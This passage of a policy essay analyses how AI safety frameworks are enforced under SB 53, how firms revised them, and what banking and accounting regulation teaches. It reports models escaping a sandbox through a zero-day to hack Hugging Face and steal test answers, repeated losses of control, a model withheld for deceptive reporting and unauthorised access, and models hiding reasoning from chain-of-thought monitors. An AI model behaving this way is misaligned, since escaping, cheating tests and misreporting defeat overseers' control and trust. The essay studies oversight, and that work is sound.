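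OpenAI's defense was that it had intended the framework to require the safeguards for internal use when a model had both a High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High rating alone was enough. It promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

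The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

The two sides disagreed less about the facts. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it reviewed that use only afterward. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. So if the framework required safeguards that met that standard, OpenAI's own report is good evidence that it released the model without them.

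The evidence about autonomy was weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. OpenAI was at least partly responsible for this gap. When it revised the framework, it made long-range autonomy a "research category", which it would investigate without the formal thresholds it sets for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected at the time that autonomy was emerging too quickly for this. OpenAI then argued that it did not need the safeguards because long-range autonomy was absent.

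The system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI on this point. CAISI, the federal evaluator, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). A court would probably want to hear this evidence, but it would not settle the matter, because persisting at an assigned task is not the same as operating independently.

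A court would also have to decide whether the note in the system card changed the framework or only explained what it had always meant. If it only explained the framework, OpenAI may have complied. If it changed the framework, the older wording applied until the change took effect, and OpenAI had to publish the revised framework with its reasons. Courts should be wary of accepting a developer's later account of what it intended. Otherwise, a developer could interpret any ambiguous promise however it liked once the model was ready. But drafting errors do happen, and OpenAI disclosed this one voluntarily. If the state punished it harshly for doing so, other developers might stop publishing such notes.

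The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Johnston summarized the law as requiring a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, change it when necessary and not violate it.

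### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The framework's definitions began to matter more in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a locked-down test environment inside the company. They used a *zero-day*, a previously undiscovered security flaw, to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

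Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. A model can qualify as Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

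Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack but saw room for dispute. The framework refers to zero-days "of all severity levels", and the models may not have used the most severe kind, such as flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. This objection applies only to the first way of qualifying. To dispute the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy was not really new, that Hugging Face was not well defended, or that the models had more than a general goal.

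OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Johnston also returned to the February dispute, arguing that these models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily say they lacked long-range autonomy. SB 53 had required OpenAI to comply with its framework since January, although Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment.

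California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into this incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued OpenAI over the incident in San Francisco.

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53, the newer and narrower AI statute. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned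 that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The company also said it takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry safety standards. If other labs do have the same problem, that might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal, but it would be a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI described those precautions misleadingly.

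The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which sounds like a claim under SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they avoid the dispute over the word "Critical". They also let the state ask for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so Bonta did not have to choose permanently between it and the older laws.

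If the allegations are true, the case shows that the state can enforce a broad promise when the conduct is bad enough. "Constant oversight" has no exact definition, but few people would say a company maintained it if the company learned of its own models' attack from the victim. Vague wording protects a developer most when its conduct is borderline. Florida has also sued OpenAI for deception, alleging that it hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Neither suit has yet established how a court would treat an ambiguous safety framework.

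### How much outsiders can verify

Outside researchers who grade developers run into similar problems with wording and evidence. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyze, treat and govern risks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear capability threshold for pausing development, which are the parts an attorney general would find most useful.

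Those scores measure only what companies promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed what companies did. They turned eight commitments from 2023 into a scoring rubric and used public information to grade the 16 companies that had signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the company had disclosed nothing that earned credit, so outsiders can't always tell whether its security was poor or good but undisclosed.

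Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, criticizes California's SB 53 for lacking verification. The state neither requires audits nor sends inspectors to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Developers write their own summaries for the state of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. The public will get only anonymized, combined figures about incidents and whistleblower reports, starting in January 2027.

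Incident reporting might not have revealed the Hugging Face attack either. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if the models had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not require it to tell the state about the attack, or about most of the 80 other times it lost control.

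Supporters of disclosure reply that a published promise helps other people do the checking, including whistleblowers, plaintiffs and auditors.

Whistleblowers are in a fairly good position to report broken commitments. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test can compare its conduct with a public document. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, not proof. If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

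SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups, who are often the first to compare a company's promises with its conduct.

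Lawsuits are a more limited way to enforce these commitments. SB 53 does not let private plaintiffs sue over a breach of a developer's framework, but someone who was harmed could use the breach as evidence of negligence. Investors might use it to argue that the company misled them. A precise promise is better evidence in either case, since a jury can see that the company broke it without first deciding what it meant.

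Audits would answer the criticism most directly, and auditors could check a company against its published framework. However, even the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. An auditor could confirm that two people approved each export of weights, but if a company promised only "sufficient" safeguards, the auditor could do little more than confirm that it had a process for deciding what was sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation is therefore right about California's law as it stands, and audits will only partly fix the problem where the promises are vague.

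The state can have the legal power to demand records and still not get them. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a subpoena after a public incident produces so little, routine access for an auditor or regulator would be valuable. The European Commission can already demand access to models.

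### Wording, detection or the size of the fine?

None of this deters a developer unless the chance of a sanction times the penalty exceeds the gain from a breach. Suppose a developer can release a model four weeks early by skipping a promised safeguard, and the model raises its revenue by 5% during those weeks. The gain is about 0.4% of a year's revenue. The table gives the chance of a sanction needed to deter the breach, assuming the maximum fine for one violation and treating euros as dollars.

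| | Company with $500 million in yearly revenue | Company with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | $1.9 million | $77 million |
| California, $1 million | Fine too small even if certain | Fine too small even if certain |
| New York, $3 million for a later violation | 64% | Fine too small even if certain |
| EU, 3% of turnover | 13% | 13% |

SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so in this example a single California fine could not deter any company the requirement covers, no matter how well the commitment is worded or how reliably violations are detected.

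The state might be able to prove several violations at once. Nolan reported that penalties for GPT-5.3-Codex could run into the millions, but SB 53 does not specify whether a release without safeguards is one violation or a new one each day. If each day counted as a violation, the penalty for four weeks would be up to $28 million. That would deter the smaller company if the chance of a sanction was above 7%, but it would still not deter the larger one.

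Under SB 53 alone, the size of the penalties is the weakest part of enforcement. The Unfair Competition Law can lead to larger ones. Its maximum is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a misleading statement as a separate violation for each person who received it, so the maximum for a statement that reached 100,000 people would be $250 million. A court order restricting how a developer tests its models could cost the developer even more.

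When the stakes are that high, enforcing commitments about a company's internal activity depends more on detecting violations than on how the commitments are worded. Outsiders learned of the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI published it, and of the July attack because the models' victim was outside the company. If a model sabotaged internal research, there might be neither a published report nor an outside victim to reveal it.

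Wording mattered most in the February dispute, where outsiders had much of the evidence but still could not agree on what OpenAI had promised. Vague wording is also the easiest of the three weaknesses to fix. A legislature could require each framework to name the test that triggers a safeguard and the person who decides, and require the safeguard whenever the developer has no valid test. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have chosen its own safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not have skipped them on the grounds that the model lacked an ability OpenAI had no reliable way to measure.

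## Whether flexible wording has helped safety practice adapt

Wording that is hard to enforce might still be useful if it lets companies improve their safeguards faster than legislators can rewrite a law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their safety frameworks often enough to test this. If flexibility works as developers claim, the frameworks should change soon after new risks or better methods appear, and most changes should strengthen protection. The claim would be weaker if companies mostly loosened their promises, or changed them when a competitor or an upcoming release made them inconvenient.

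The record can show how companies used the freedom they had, but not what would have happened with less, because no developer has yet worked under a detailed safety law.

### Twelve revisions in 21 months

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table lists the main changes since then. The changes to Anthropic's policy come mostly from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the dates of Google's versions come from Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

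| Revision | Added risk | Stronger safeguard | Weaker safeguard | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | AI that speeds up AI research | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model, not three; autonomous replication no longer triggers safeguards | New definition of safety levels |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Models that deceive their developers | | | |
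| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Help for state weapons programs | | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Misalignment during internal use | | Persuasion dropped; requirements may change if a rival is careless | Five criteria for which risks count |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | | | Sophisticated insiders excluded from a security standard | |
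| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | | | Risk assessment process |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | | Public risk reports, some with outside review | No unilateral commitment to pause | |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | | | | May pause in other cases too |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | | Higher security bar | | Governance section and glossary |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | | A trust that helps oversee the company can order outside review | | |
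| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | | | | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | | Must disclose that it redacted a report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Automated research threshold |

Nine of the 12 revisions added a risk or strengthened a safeguard, and six weakened something. Five did both. This count is a poor guide to whether protection grew overall, because it weights changing who may read a report the same as dropping a promise to pause.

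The companies sometimes moved in opposite directions. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the earlier version had covered models persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act against their own beliefs. Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard in 2025, while Google's 2026 revision added protection against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That review welcomed the change but called the new governance section thin and noted that Google still relied on its own judgment. The standards differ in other ways, but the companies would probably have agreed more often if new evidence alone had driven the revisions.

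Anthropic's early changes to its safety policy are the best evidence for flexibility. The 2023 version specified details such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's hidden abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer before a dangerous threshold. Thirteen months later, Anthropic replaced these with general requirements because new research could make specific methods outdated. It also found that testing every three months led staff to repeat tests when they could have been improving them. A statute that copied the 2023 numbers would have kept requiring these methods after Anthropic had dropped them.

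Anthropic also had trouble defining when AI has automated AI research. It added a threshold in October 2024 and had reworded it at least three times by July 2026. One way to cross it now is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two did before, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic decided that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is defensible, but it means AI could be responsible for most of a company's progress without triggering the safeguards.

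The timing of the insider exclusion is harder to defend. Anthropic introduced the exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but if a company can rewrite a security standard shortly before it has to meet it, people will suspect that it could not meet the old one.

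### When practice moves before the text

OpenAI's framework had gone 16 months without a new version when the Hugging Face attack happened. By August 18, 2026, OpenAI was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's practice changed faster than its framework. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its upcoming Astra model. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it gave Astra that rating, a first for any of its models, and required stronger safeguards. Lehane reported on September 9 that OpenAI had begun monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning. By September 28, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that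 structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

This is roughly what supporters of flexibility predict. OpenAI did not need a legislature's permission to add a safeguard. But SB 53 does not cover safeguards that are missing from the framework, so OpenAI could also drop one of those without announcing it.

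Developers may also be able to shield promises from legal enforcement by keeping them separate from their compliance documents. Anthropic notes in its policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers California and EU requirements, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. If a court accepted that division, the most ambitious promises might not be enforceable under SB 53.

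### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

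This makes some sense, because a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. But a second unguarded model can still add to the danger, for example if it is more capable or easier to use. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met most of the conditions, and outsiders could easily check only one of them, the public acknowledgment.

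*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praised the revision for covering misalignment during internal use, which the old version barely mentioned. The reviewer still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy matched capability levels with the mitigations needed to keep risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no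 longer commits to taking the industry-wide steps alone.

It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protection is worse than theirs.

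If three developers reached this level together and one of them had poor safeguards, neither promise would apply, and Anthropic could continue without breaking a commitment. It might still pause, and in April it added a sentence saying it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

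*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. It accepts that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic could have stated this condition from the start, and that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

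Anthropic replaced the promise it gave up with public reports and goals. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models and includes a section on where the assessment might be wrong. In October, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met one of its goals almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Outsiders can learn more from these documents than they could before, but a report that a risk is high does not oblige anyone to stop.

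The collective action argument supports binding rules better than flexible ones. If every developer had to meet the same minimum before training a dangerous model, pausing would not let a careless competitor in the same country take the lead. Anthropic largely agrees, and wrote that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. The lack of firm law was one of Anthropic's reasons for weakening its own promise, so flexible laws may make voluntary practice less strict over time.

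### A rule that would have dated

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer or act. A second model can read that text for signs of planned misbehavior. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers invest in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it "may be fragile".

Suppose a legislature had required frontier developers that autumn to monitor all their models' visible reasoning. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

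One AISI test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's visible reasoning cannot catch a plan the model never writes down.

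The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing out the steps, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

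By December 2026, a developer could have read everything its models wrote, complied fully with the 2025 rule and still missed a good deal. People who favor principles warn about this kind of failure.

But the rule might have done a lot of good before it became obsolete, since a rule can save lives or prevent break-ins in a single year. OpenAI introduced universal monitoring of reasoning and actions for Astra only in 2026, and it adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. That overhead gives a company an obvious reason to delay monitoring. If the 2025 duty had covered testing and required prompt review, a monitor might have caught the models while they were still attacking Hugging Face.

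How quickly a specific rule dates also depends on how it is drafted. A legislature could have required developers to test whether their monitoring works, without naming a monitoring method. For example, a developer might have to stage 200 cases of misbehavior and detect at least 190. If visible reasoning became less informative and the monitor found only 150, the developer would have to add something else, such as checks on the model's actions or internal activity. This rule sets a precise number but would have dated much more slowly than one that named a method. However, the staged cases might be easier to catch than real ones, and a model might recognize them as tests.

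O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that gains in AI capabilities must not reduce scrutability, meaning people's ability to examine what a system is doing. That principle would last longer than a duty to read visible reasoning, but a regulator would still need a measure like the detection test to know whether a company had broken it.

### Holding back without a legal order

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected major improvements from the model, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra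 because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the decision was probably expensive.

No state law sets a score that a model must reach on such tests, but SB 53 holds OpenAI to its own framework. Earlier that month, Lehane had written that the framework requires OpenAI to slow or stop when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. If that requirement covers these test results, SB 53 may have made OpenAI's caution a legal duty, but OpenAI would still have been the first to decide what "sufficiently" meant. The EU Code also leaves the criteria for release to the company.

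Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not be making that decision. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and other developers might not be as careful. Jackson also noted that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI withheld one model while still selling another with some of the same faults, and outsiders could not see what threshold it had used.

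Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing capabilities to work that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

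None of the three state laws requires a developer to meet a safety standard before it starts training, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Anthropic's own policy probably didn't require the delay either, since the race was too close for Anthropic to be clearly in the lead. Anthropic paused nine months after it gave up its commitment to do so, which supports its claim that it would still be cautious without the commitment.

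Both decisions show that companies sometimes do more than the law requires. But the decisions are weak evidence for keeping the law flexible, because a stricter minimum would not have stopped OpenAI from withholding a model or Anthropic from waiting. Both cases also became public, whereas a company that releases a model despite a poor test result has little reason to announce it, so nobody knows how often companies use their discretion that way.

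### Rules that can change

A legislature worried about outdated rules can make them easier to update. OpenAI proposed something like this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), which asked governments to establish safeguards now and strengthen the rules "as capabilities evolve".

The computing threshold is a good test because it is one of the few exact numbers in the laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set it at 10²⁶ operations and required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. Commerce kept the number in a draft rule in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order the following January. California, New York and Illinois then adopted the same number.

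Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple. If algorithms improved at that rate, a developer in July 2026, when Illinois enacted its law, would have needed about a twentieth of the computing power to match an October 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which models the law is supposed to cover. The threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, but rise with the computing power developers use if it is meant to cover only the largest models.

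| Years after the law | Threshold to keep covering the same ability | Threshold to keep covering only the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, the two answers differ by a factor of 81. A regulator that can change the threshold therefore needs the legislature to state the threshold's purpose. An automatic yearly adjustment would also need a stated purpose, and it would become less accurate over time if progress did not follow the formula.

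The main ways to update a rule have different weaknesses when applied to this number.

| Method | How the threshold would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review, as in California | A state department recommends changes every year | The old number stays until the legislature votes |
| A threshold the regulator may change, as in the EU | The European Commission amends it, unless Parliament or the member states' Council objects | The regulator may not use the power, or may use it to weaken the law |
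| Expiry date | The number lapses unless the legislature renews it | A deadlock leaves no threshold |
| Agency standards | An agency replaces the number with tests of what models can do | It needs expert staff and access to models |

A bill that California's governor signs in the fall normally takes effect the next January. If the department recommended a change in January, the new threshold would apply a year later at the earliest, and by then algorithms could have improved threefold again. The EU procedure can be faster because Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. However, the Commission has to prepare the change first.

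The Biden order shows that giving an agency the power to change a threshold does not ensure that the agency will use it, although the order lasted only fifteen months and 10²⁶ may still have been a sensible number in 2024. A later legislature could require the regulator to publish a decision on the threshold every year, with reasons even if it leaves the number unchanged. It could also set an expiry date for the number only, with a default value if nobody acts, so that the duty to test models would continue during a deadlock.

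The companies' revisions suggest which parts of a law need this treatment. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its capability thresholds and testing methods, but it has kept and expanded its duties to name a responsible officer, handle employees' reports of violations and record every change to the policy. A legislature could put duties like those in the statute and leave test protocols to an agency. Following Schuett and colleagues' advice to add rules as practices mature would then depend less on finding time in a legislative session.

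The EU can also designate smaller models directly, which limits the damage from an outdated compute threshold. California has no such power, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside SB 53 until the legislature changed the definition.

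## What other regulated industries found

Banks, accountants, factories and oil companies have worked under both precise rules and broad duties for decades. Researchers and official reviewers have studied the results in each industry, though few could isolate the effect of how the requirements were worded.

### Northern Rock and its supervisors

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator that fined Citigroup under two broad principles, relied on similar principles to keep banks sound. A bank had to manage its risks properly. Its board decided what that meant in practice, and the FSA's supervisors were supposed to challenge the board if they disagreed.

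Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, had grown by taking short-term loans from other banks instead of attracting deposits, according to a US embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In August 2007, it could no longer borrow this way. It turned to the Bank of England for emergency funds, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalized the bank in February 2008.

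About eighteen months before Northern Rock's rescue, an FSA panel gave the bank the lightest level of supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors later found that too few people were supervising the bank, and that supervisors had not pressed its managers rigorously about the weakness of its business model as markets changed. Officials also failed to record key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.

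The audit is good evidence that oversight was weak, but the auditors did not set out to test the principles. They examined how officials supervised one bank and did not compare it with a bank under stricter rules. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether this affected the outcome. The outcome also depended on how well the authorities handled a crisis. In 2004 they had identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank but had not made fixing them a priority, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a review by the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog.

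After the audit, the FSA's board confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The board had an obvious interest in blaming poor supervision rather than the approach itself. But the duty to manage risk properly did give supervisors ample grounds to question a bank that depended so heavily on one source of money. Many American banks failed in the same crisis under more detailed rules, so such rules would not have guaranteed safety.

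The principles were still partly to blame. Principles need more supervision than rules do, and the FSA had decided to supervise Northern Rock less. Its philosophy also gave the main responsibility to each firm's board and managers, which made it easier for a busy supervisor to leave a bank alone. A cap on short-term borrowing would have given even an understaffed team a number to check.

### Building a lease to pass the test

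A company that leases a machine for almost all of its working life has in effect bought it with borrowed money. Accounting standards therefore distinguish a *capital lease*, which adds the machine and the debt to the company's balance sheet, from an *operating lease*, which until recently did not. Under the American standard used until a few years ago, a lease was a capital lease if it covered at least 75% of the machine's expected life. The international standard required the same treatment if the lease covered "the major part" of that life. In both systems, the company's finance staff classified the lease and auditors checked their decision.

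The precise version is easy to get around. Suppose a company wants to lease a machine for seven and a half years of its expected ten-year life. That lease reaches the 75% threshold, but one of seven years and four months covers only 73%, so the company can keep the debt off its balance sheet by giving up two months. Legal scholars call this *creative compliance*, which means obeying the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose.

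Companies seem to have done this on a large scale. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Hunter, Rose and colleagues) cites research by Imhoff and Thomas (1988), which found that after the United States adopted its lease standard, companies that had relied heavily on capital leases cut them sharply and their operating leases rose correspondingly. The threshold was only part of the reason. The same standard also moved capital leases from the footnotes to the balance sheet, which gave companies a motive to avoid them, and companies could use the threshold to work out how.

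*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease under a more precise or a less precise standard. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which made the company's results look better. They also agreed with one another more, even though consistency is one of the main arguments for precise rules. Officers applying the precise standard reported less aggressively when the company had a strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its accounts.

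Hunter and colleagues repeated part of this work with 135 experienced finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh. Each participant played the controller of an invented company whose earnings were just short of what analysts expected. Classifying a lease as an operating lease would close the gap. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth. Even the 75% rule required interpretation, because participants had to judge whether the renewal rent was low enough for the eighth year to count toward the lease term.

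The researchers also varied the executives' pay. They told half the participants that executives could sell their company stock at any time, and the other half that executives had to hold it for at least five years. Participants then rated the lease from 1 (definitely operating) to 10 (definitely capital).

As in the earlier study, the vaguer standard produced more cautious accounting when executives could sell immediately, but the pattern reversed when they had to wait. The average rating under the vague standard fell from 6.9 to 5.1, toward the treatment that hid the debt, while ratings under the precise standard did not change significantly. Participants who expected to be judged on long-term results apparently felt freer to use the vague wording to keep long-term debt off the books.

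Participants with the vague standard thought "the major part" meant at least 63% on average. This complicates both findings, since those participants may have looked cautious partly because they were applying a stricter test than 75%. Adjusting for this did not change the results. But when Hunter and colleagues kept only the participants who read the phrase as meaning 70% to 80%, the reversal was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level, perhaps because so few people were left.

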